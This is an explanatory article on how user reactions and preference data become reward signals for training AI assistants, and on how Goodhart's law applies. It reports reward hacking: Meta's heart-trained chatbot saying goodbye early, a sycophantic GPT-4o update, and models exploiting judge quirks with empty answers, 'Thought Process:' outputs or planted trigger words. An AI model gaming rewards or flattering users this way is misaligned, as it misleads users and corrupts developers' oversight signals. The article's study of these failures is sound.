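# Choosing reward and preference signals for training AI assistants, and how models game them

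## How users' reactions become training rewards

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that continues text, which its developer has trained further to answer requests usefully. Much of this further training uses a reward signal, which is a number assigned to each answer. Training adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher rewards. For some requests, such as arithmetic or code, a computer can calculate the reward on its own by checking the result or running tests. Most of what people want from an assistant, such as advice, explanations, letters or company, can't be checked this way, so developers rely on how people react to the answers.

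Training on reactions is one of several stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists three methods that developers apply once a model has learned to continue text: imitation of good example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. He describes the preference stage as mostly about style and subtle likes and dislikes that are hard to quantify. To show what the whole sequence changes, he uses a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. An untuned model gave the right name and then continued with fragments of web text, while a tuned one answered in two tidy sentences.

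### From a heart on the screen to a changed model

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to attach a heart to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned those hearts into a reward signal.

Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the user gave the answer a heart or 0 if not. An answer got a 0 if it annoyed the user, but also if it delighted a user who moved on without leaving a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get hearts, so a random sample would have been almost all zeros. The team instead built a set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. At the natural rate, collecting that many hearts takes roughly 100 million messages.

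The next step is to train a reward model, which predicts a human reaction and whose predictions serve as the reward signal. The team took a small version of Meta's Llama 3, replaced the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. They called this model P[Love]. Hearts were a hundred times more common in the training set than in real use, so the model's output is better for ranking answers than for predicting how often users will tap the heart.

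Training uses a second model to save human effort, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The assistant produces new answers throughout training, and no user has reacted to any of them. Meta's run took on the order of 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, or more than a million examples in total, and no company could wait for a person to react to every candidate answer.

The last step updates the assistant itself. A larger Llama model wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the next update used the highest-scoring one to make similar answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its starting point. Meta then randomly assigned users to a version without this training or to one of two versions trained on hearts. The version trained more strongly on hearts received 28% more of them, up from about 0.10% of messages to 0.128%.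 Its tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, which users hadn't asked for but which were associated with hearts.

### Learning from comparisons

A heart is a label on one answer. Paid annotators more often see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, because people are inconsistent when they hand out marks. The standard way to turn such choices into rewards is a formula that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

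P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give 50%. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters.

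To fit the reward model, a training program goes through pairs that people have already judged and adjusts the rewards so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices they made. If the annotator in the example picked A, the program adjusts the rewards only slightly. If the annotator picked B, which the model had given a 27% chance, the program pushes on the difference between the two rewards nearly three times as strongly.

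Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant using people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of many prompts, and each ranking was split into pairs (nine answers make 36). A reward model trained on the pairs scored new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to produce answers with higher scores. The program subtracted from each score a penalty that grew as the assistant's wording departed from that of the starting model. This guards against overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher reward signal still brings more benefit. Annotators preferred the answers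 of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the same goal as RLHF, a high reward minus a penalty for drift, and derived the best possible model under that goal. Its probability for each answer differs from the starting model's by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. The reward therefore equals β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, where β is the strength of the penalty.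 The shared term cancels when two answers are compared, so this expression can replace the rewards in the pairwise formula, and the program can adjust the assistant directly to fit the human choices. Training on each pair makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest where the model had the order wrong. DPO needs only a stored collection of pairs, and the choices in it can be guesses. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained eight small models with a variant of DPO on pairs whose winner another model had predicted, in some runs from users' mouse movements and gaze.

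### Several rewards at once

Developers seldom train on one reaction alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its reinforcement learning as a mix of reward signals from different sources. Among other things, these signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says that the sets of signals it chooses and the weights it gives them shape how the finished model behaves.

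Changing the weights can change which answer wins. Suppose answer X scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for being liked, while answer Y scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for being liked, X wins by 0.75 to 0.63. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Y wins by 0.69 to 0.65. OpenAI wrote its account after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had flattered users. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Meta used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and applied each reward to its own set of prompts. The milder version gave hearts a weight of 0.1 and drew 9.7% more of them, while the version that gave them 0.3 drew 28% more.

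Users' reactions can also shape an assistant without serving as its reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The developers judged these predictive models too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning, so they used them as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. Before a release, OpenAI compares versions on small groups of users by their ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Choosing which version to ship this way also moves the assistant toward what users' reactions favor, but in fewer and larger steps than training on those reactions directly.

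### Why paid annotators are not enough

Professional annotators still produce much of the preference data behind the best-known models, and they are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with the data typically delivered over about six weeks. The data also works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer cannot buy one large collection and keep using it for years. Many teams now have another AI model judge the answers, which is far cheaper. Lambert notes that academic studies find the results comparable, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

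Cost is only one drawback of using annotators, who also have to judge other people's requests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and might misread what the user wanted. Han and colleagues object that annotators apply guidelines that researchers wrote and everyday users may not share.

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they point to earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings can make people less satisfied. The large majority who rate nothing still read, scroll, copy, retype and leave. Recording this behaviour adds no labelling cost and yields far more data than any annotation budget could buy.

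### From ratings to brain recordings

The candidate signals can be roughly ordered by how much deliberate judgement they contain. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, while implicit feedback is a reaction the system records without asking the user for feedback.

Ratings are among the most deliberate reactions. They include thumbs, stars, hearts, and choices between two answers shown side by side, which ChatGPT has sometimes asked users to make. The line between deliberate and implicit reactions is not always clear. Han and colleagues class the heart as implicit, although a user has to press and hold to give it.

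Users also react by doing something with an answer for their own purposes, such as copying a useful passage into a document or sending an itinerary to friends (*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, 2026). In coding work, the user's next message is informative too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats a new requirement as a sign that the user accepted the last result, and a rephrased request as a sign that the assistant misunderstood. Inaction is much harder to interpret, because a satisfied user may have no reason to copy anything.

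Clicks and time are less direct signals. They include dwell time, which is how long someone stays on a page or an answer, and whether the person comes back the next day. Companies call these measures engagement. Search engines and recommender systems have relied on clicks for decades, but Chang and colleagues observe that chatbots get few of them because users seldom follow the links in an answer. Data on time is plentiful but ambiguous, since a fascinating answer and a confusing one can both take four minutes to read.

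Mouse movement, gaze, facial expression and heartbeat involve hardly any decision by the user. A developer cannot tell what a drifting cursor means just by looking at it and has to fit a model to find out. Chang and colleagues did this by asking the same users which answer they preferred, so they relied on explicit feedback to interpret the implicit signal.

Brain recordings can also capture users' reactions. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity at the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure blood oxygenation near the brain's surface, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a scanner to measure it throughout the brain. To turn a recording into a reward, a developer needs a decoder, a model that infers a mental state such as satisfaction. An encoding model instead predicts the brain's response to a text, image or video.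 It could in principle score an answer that nobody has read, much as P[Love] does by predicting hearts.

### Goodhart's law

All of these are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of what one cares about, and training turns them into targets. Goodhart's law holds that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. For example, a call centre manager might notice that the best staff finish their calls quickly, and start paying a bonus for short calls. Some staff will solve problems faster, but others will transfer difficult callers or hang up on them. The average call will get shorter, and the manager will no longer be able to use call length to judge who is good at the job.

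The same problem occurred on a small scale with Meta's heart reactions. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and the version trained most heavily on them began saying goodbye before users had finished. This is gaming, also called reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal in ways that don't improve what it was meant to measure.

Careful paid annotation does not remove the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks in the labelling process. The same pool of paid labellers supplied the training data and judged the finished models, so a good result showed that the model had learned to satisfy those labellers, but not that their judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

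## Deciding what the signal should measure

A thumbs-up can measure one thing well and another poorly, so a developer has to decide what to measure before choosing a signal. The four main candidates are momentary choice, considered preference, experience during use, and longer-term wellbeing. For many requests, the same response is best by all four standards, as when someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol and needs the right number. When people ask about their own plans, worries and relationships, the best response depends on which standard the developer uses.

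### One business plan, four best answers

Suppose a user shares her plan to leave her job and put her savings into a meal-kit business, and asks the assistant what it thinks. She will sell each box for £30, but the ingredients cost £18, delivery £9 and packaging £5. She hasn't noticed that she will lose £2 on every box, and that selling more boxes will increase her losses.

Momentary choice is what she picks, clicks or asks for at the time. If she compares several answers late in the evening, she may well pick one that calls the idea exciting and offers to draw up a five-year forecast. Then she asks for the forecast, and then a logo.

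Considered preference is what she would choose after reflection and with the relevant facts, which include the £2. If she knew about it, she would want an answer that opens with the loss, shows the sum and works out what price would cover her costs.

Experience is how the conversation feels while it lasts. The most enjoyable answer might start a relaxed talk about her recipes and why she wants to work for herself, and hardly mention costs. It doesn't need to lure her into another task.

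Longer-term wellbeing is how her life goes over the following months and years, including her finances, her friendships and her ability to manage without the assistant. The best answer by this measure may be one that has her redo the costing herself and suggests selling twenty boxes to strangers before she resigns. She might not choose that answer even after reflection, because it is slower and more irritating than the verdict she came for.

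*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still criticise, so a skilled adviser could satisfy several of these targets at once. But if the only signal is her choice that evening, training does not directly reward the model for keeping the criticism.

People often choose the flattering assistant. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Their choices therefore measured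 the feeling of being understood, and a developer would be mistaken to treat them as votes for the best advice.

### Choosing, feeling and remembering

The gap between what people choose and what they feel is an old problem in economics. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separate two meanings of "utility" in *Back to Bentham?*. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which economists infer from what people choose. Experienced utility is the pleasure or discomfort of the outcome itself, which is how the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word in 1789.

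They illustrate this with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is equally willing to use either toaster. An observer who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

People with ordinary memories make a milder version of the same mistake. In one experiment that Kahneman and his co-authors describe, participants held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water was warmed, without their knowledge, to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more. When the 32 participants had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

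This happens because people judge an episode mainly by averaging its most intense moment and its end. Most participants felt the pain ease, and their ratings on a 14-point scale averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain was never worse than 8.5, they would remember the short trial as an 8.5 and the long one as about 6.5, the average of 8.5 and 4.4. Duration barely affects these judgments. Colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every minute, and their later judgments had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak and end but only 0.03 with the procedure's length. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for an extra minute in half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients, milder than what came before, and those who had it remembered the whole procedure as less bad.

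Kahneman and colleagues call such after-the-fact judgements remembered utility, and a rating at the end of a chat is one of them. If the same rule applies to chats, a model could raise its ratings by ending warmly, however the rest of the chat went. To measure the experience itself, a developer would have to sample it along the way and add up the moments, weighting each by how long it lasted. An easier approximation is to ask people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

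We don't know how far these results apply to assistants. The episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant moments with unpleasant ones, whereas users take an active part in a conversation and can have both kinds of moment within five minutes. Kahneman and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where someone has already judged that experience is the right criterion. It probably isn't for the woman with the meal kits, because the sting of hearing about the £2 matters little compared with her savings.

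Considered preferences can also be mistaken. In two experiments, participants could not predict how their taste for ice cream, yoghurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption. Someone who thinks carefully about which assistant she wants may be just as wrong about how the twentieth conversation will feel.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

Besides memory, impulses that people would rather not have can also make their choices differ from what benefits them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl out of kindness, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away.

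Their mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item the reflective self is still interested with probability q, and once its interest runs out it gains nothing more from the session. While the interest lasts, each item is worth v on average. For every item, the model also subtracts W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

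A session then has two phases. The useful phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net benefit of v − W. After that the user would like to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next item, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average at a cost of W each. Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

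The reflective self can foresee this, so it stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows some cases with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Too hard to put down | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

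In the model, sessions can double in length because the content stays interesting for longer, which doubles the user's benefit, or because it becomes harder to put down, which halves the benefit. A platform that records only session length cannot tell which has happened. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, engagement climbs steadily until the user abruptly quits. The platform makes this mistake even though it only wants to make its users happy, because it assumes that their behavior shows what they want.

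Engagement can be misleading even when the user has no impulsive side. Suppose a short tutorial has two items worth 6 each, for a net benefit of 10. A rambling version has five items worth 2 each, for a net benefit of only 5, but produces a longer session. For the same reason, an assistant that spread its review of the business plan over a dozen messages would look more engaging.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a safe guide when nothing on offer is very hard to put down and everything has about the same value. To check whether a product meets these conditions, they suggest asking people after a session how they feel about the time they spent. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down.

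This is theory, and it would take experiments to find out whether real feeds behave like crisps or like salad. The model also rests on an openly stated value judgement that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones.

### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists have found a similar split in the brain. Wanting is the pull towards a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review a theory they first published in 1993. They propose that a brain system that uses dopamine produces the wanting of drugs and other rewards, but not the pleasure of consuming them. In vulnerable people, drug use makes this system over-responsive for a long time, so they want the drug more without liking it more.

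*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* says that pleasure depends on a smaller and more fragile brain circuit than desire does, and gives this as one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. In people, drugs that block dopamine receptors and diets that lower dopamine release reduced the reported wish for more of a food or drug but left ratings of its pleasure unchanged. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cites these results but holds that wanting and reward value normally go together, and that they separate mostly when something interferes with the dopamine system, as in addiction to cocaine or amphetamine.

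This research makes it possible for people to want a chatbot more while liking it less, but it doesn't show that they do. A return visit shows wanting, and most people who come back probably enjoyed themselves last time. To find the exceptions, researchers have to measure both over weeks of use. (Whether brain recordings can separate the two is a further question.)

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

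Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To vary a chatbot's friendliness by degrees, they adjusted the model itself instead of giving it written instructions. They found a direction in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship, meaning humour, displays of emotion, personal disclosures and signs of investment in the user. Adding different amounts of it produced five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (intensely warm).

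In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had a single session and answered questions a month later. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. To measure liking, they asked participants after each conversation to rate how likeable and engaging it was from 0 to 100. The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

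In the first session, participants rated the chatbot's warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Warmth made no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Averaged over the month, sadness at the end of the week was 6 points higher with the warm versions. Sadness rose over time in every group, and more steeply in the warm ones, while participants felt less understood by the chatbot. People who had talked to a warm version also rated their chance of seeking AI companionship in future almost 6 points higher. A single session had no such effect a month later.

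Kirk's team then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. In 13.8%, liking rose but wanting did not. The other 23.0% wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, which the team regards as a sign of dependency. The researchers estimate that this pattern will develop in one more person for every 23 who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and in one more for every 11 who discuss emotional matters with a warm chatbot instead of policy with a cold one.

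After a month, participants who used warm and cold versions did not differ detectably on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. Warm versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points right after a conversation, but that boost also wore off over the weeks. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

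A developer comparing the warm and cold versions would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the target. The warm version does much better in a test after one conversation and slightly better on experience over the month, though by a much smaller margin, while neither version does better on the wellbeing questionnaires. The most appealing dose of warmth was +0.5, and the warmest version did worse on both liking and attachment. The median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28 on the same scale, and the 100 models the team tested had been getting warmer since 2023. Kirk and colleagues suspect that training on reactions to single conversations is part of the reason, though their trial did not test what made those models warm.

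The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking. It rests largely on one question about sadness, and reported sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People also normally feel sad when something they enjoyed ends. The four-way sorting uses only the direction of change, so small changes count as much as large ones. Turning up the relationship-seeking made the chatbot warmer but also much more sycophantic on standard tests, so some of its early appeal may have come from flattery.

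### The charge of paternalism

If the signal measures anything other than users' momentary choices, the developer can discount what users did in favour of what they supposedly wanted or needed. Critics call this paternalism, with several good arguments. A developer who trains for wellbeing needs a theory of the good life, which following users' choices doesn't require, and applies that theory to everyone who uses the product. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that helps people flourish, concedes that it is unclear whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant that tries to infer people's "true" values without principled limits may project arbitrary interpretations onto their behaviour. A company that decides what is good for its users may also favour whatever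 makes it more money, such as keeping them subscribed for longer.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that assistants should act as fiduciaries, advisers who, like lawyers, have a duty to put the client's interests first. It considers the objection that an assistant devoted to the user's health might refuse to say which vape is best, which many adults would resent. The paper replies that a fiduciary has no moral authority over the client, who still makes the decision. Heavy-handed guidance can also provoke people into resisting it, as *Position* (2026) acknowledges while arguing for training models on long-term wellbeing.

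The experiments on memory undermine one popular argument for deference, that people can be left alone because they know what is good for them. Kahneman and colleagues draw this conclusion but do not mean to support paternalism. They think the better reasons to leave people alone are the value of freedom and the danger that those with power to coerce will abuse it.

Freedom entitles the woman with the meal kits to her five-year forecast, and to open the business if she still wants to, but it doesn't oblige the developer to train the next model towards whatever answer made people like her ask for a forecast. Declining to use her click as a reward doesn't override her decision, as refusing her request would.

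Following users' choices in the moment isn't neutral either. *Full-Stack Alignment* observes that an assistant built to satisfy expressed wishes will reinforce impulses that users later reject. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, concludes that optimising for short-term satisfaction may push models towards behaviour that weakens users' control over their own lives. The trials by Kirk's team raise a harder problem for anyone who defends relying on users' choices. If a month with a warm chatbot makes people more inclined to seek AI companionship, the product has helped to shape the preference that is supposed to justify it.

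*Position* goes further, arguing that free choice guided by self-interest doesn't reliably make people happier, partly because studies link self-focused attention to depression and anxiety. This is weak support for overriding anyone's choices, because an assistant can't tell from a link across many people what one user should do with her evening.

Considered preference is the strongest candidate for the main target because it corrects for impulse and missing facts while leaving the user as the judge. A developer can approximate it by asking users again a month later, when they have seen the results of the assistant's help. Wellbeing works better as a check than as a goal, since people who disagree about what flourishing is can still agree that a product has gone wrong if it leaves its users lonelier or poorer. The user's experience during the conversation deserves separate weight when people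 use the assistant for the conversation itself, as with games or company. Delayed judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so nearly all training will use quicker signals, and the developer has to find out how well each one predicts what users say later.

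## Why a signal that predicts preference can fail as a training target

Suppose a developer finds a quick signal that agrees closely with what users say about the same answers a month later. That agreement holds for the answers the assistant was giving when the developer collected the data. Training then shifts the assistant towards answers that score well, including any that score well for the wrong reasons. A signal can therefore predict preferences accurately in recorded data and still make the assistant worse when used as a training target.

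### A worked example

Suppose an assistant's answers differ only in quality, q (how sound and useful they are), and pleasing manner, m (praise, cheerfulness and reassurance). Across its ordinary answers, q and m are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true benefit to the user is V = q − 0.2m, because reassurance replaces some useful warnings. The developer can't observe V and instead records the signal S = q + 0.5m, because users react well to both quality and a pleasing manner.

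On recorded data, this signal predicts true benefit well, with a correlation of 0.79. If the developer picks two ordinary answers at random, the one with the higher signal is more beneficial about 79% of the time. That is more often than the contractors in Ouyang et al. agreed with one another.

Using the signal lightly also works. Suppose the assistant writes 16 ordinary answers to a request and the user gets the one with the highest S. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and S has a standard deviation of 1.12, so the chosen answer's signal averages 1.97. Its quality averages 1.58 and its manner 0.79. The gain in quality far outweighs the harm from the extra charm, and the true benefit averages 1.58 − 0.2 × 0.79, or +1.42.

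Training can change an answer's quality, q, and manner, m, as well as select among ordinary answers. A compliment is usually much easier to add than an insight, so the example limits the changes with the constraint 16q² + m² = 16. Under this limit, training could raise manner by 4 if it left quality unchanged, but could raise quality by only 1 if it left manner unchanged.

S is highest when a little more effort would raise it equally whether it went into quality or manner. Quality adds 1 to S per unit, and the next unit takes 32q of effort. Manner adds 0.5 per unit, and the next unit takes 2m. Setting 1/(32q) equal to 0.5/(2m) gives m = 8q, and the effort limit then gives q = 0.45 and m = 3.58. The signal reaches 2.24, higher than in the best-of-16 case, while the true benefit falls to 0.45 − 0.72, or −0.27. The average ordinary answer has a benefit of 0, so users would have been better off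 without the training. The same effort aimed directly at V would have brought them a benefit of 1.28.

The result depends on how hard it is to improve quality. If the cost limit is cq² + m² = 16, where c is the cost weight on quality, the same reasoning gives m = 0.5cq. Then

V = q − 0.2 × 0.5cq = q(1 − 0.1c)

Since q is positive, V is negative when c exceeds 10. The budget affects the size of the gain or loss but not its sign.

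| Cost weight on quality, c | Quality q | Manner m | Signal S | True benefit V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 4.47 | +3.22 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 | +0.85 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 3.38 | 2.37 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 3.58 | 2.24 | −0.27 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 3.71 | 2.15 | −0.45 |

The correlation in the recorded data is 0.79 in every row. The developer can't tell from those data which row applies, because the data show how much quality and manner vary among existing answers, not how hard each is to change. The data also contain very few answers like those training will produce, since only about one ordinary answer in 6,000 has a manner score of 3.58 or more.

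### Random errors and systematic errors

An accuracy figure has a similar weakness, because it counts mistakes without showing what they depend on. Suppose a decoder infers from a recording whether the user liked an answer. It is right 80% of the time for both liked and disliked answers, and nothing else about the answer affects the chance of a mistake. Liked answers then earn a reward of 1 in 80% of cases, and disliked answers earn it in 20%. The gap between the two average rewards, which training learns from, is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect decoder.

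Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers for tasks such as maths and programming. They give the general rule for this gap as J = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected). A decoder that is right 64% of the time, and equally accurate on good and bad answers, has a J of only 0.28.

More data can make up for random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied preference pairs in which a fraction ε of the labels point the wrong way. They adjusted DPO to allow for a known error rate and proved, for a simplified class of models, that the remaining error is at most proportional to

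1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of values the model has to learn. When 80% of labels are right, ε is 0.2 and the first factor is 1/0.6, or 1.67. To cancel it, n has to grow by 1.67², or about 2.8 times. When 64% are right, the developer needs about 12.8 times as much data. For cheap signals that is a nuisance, but it could rule out a signal that requires people to sit in a laboratory.

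If J falls to 0, more data no longer helps. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of training, which predicts that bad answers die out when J is positive, drift when it is 0 and take over when it is negative. The team trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards and saw the same change of direction at 0. In theory, a positive J affects only the speed of learning, but in real runs noise can also lower the trained model's score. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when the checker mostly rejected good programs and 14.6 when it mostly accepted bad ones, compared with 20.8 under a clean checker. Models also differ widely in how much noise they tolerate. One maths model scored 72% instead of 76% after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, while another collapsed when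 they reversed 30%.

Systematic errors in a reward signal depend on features of the answer, such as its length or a particular phrase, and training can teach a model to produce those features. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report experiments on simple arithmetic with such errors deliberately planted in the checker. A model trained with a clean checker got 85.6% of problems right. When the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it before training. Neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts which outcome will follow.

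Models also learn to exploit errors that nobody planted. In another experiment in the same survey, the judge was a language model that tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning would follow. After the assistant was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

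Maths and code problems have known right answers, so researchers can see these failures clearly. A decoder of satisfaction could fail in the same way without anyone noticing. Suppose a decoder classifies surprise as pleasure but gets almost everything else right, and is therefore accurate 80% of the time. If 20% of ordinary answers are surprising and unwelcome, training will make such answers more common, and the decoder's accuracy will fall. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

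Some systematic errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. A developer should therefore worry less about the size of an error than about whether the assistant can earn more reward by increasing it.

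### The variants of Goodhart's law

The worked example and the decoder that mislabels surprise as pleasure are both cases of Goodhart's law, but the law covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a proxy contains noise. In the simplest model the proxy is the goal plus independent random noise, so an answer with a very high score probably has both high value and good luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. If both the goal and the noise follow bell curves, the share of a high score that represents real value is

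variance of the goal ÷ (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

If answer quality has a variance of 1 and the score adds independent error with a variance of 0.25, quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. An answer that scores 2 above average is therefore, on average, only 1.6 above average in quality. Every imperfect measure has this shortfall, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

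The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares errors that follow a bell curve with errors that are occasionally enormous. With bell-curve errors, optimising the proxy still improves the true goal, but by less than hoped. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest proxy scores mostly reflect errors, and among those scores a higher one goes with a lower true value.

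Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the developer fitted too simple a rule. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length in every case, although a ten-page reply to a yes-or-no question is worse than a sentence. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when an anemometer starts to read too low because the wind is too strong for it.

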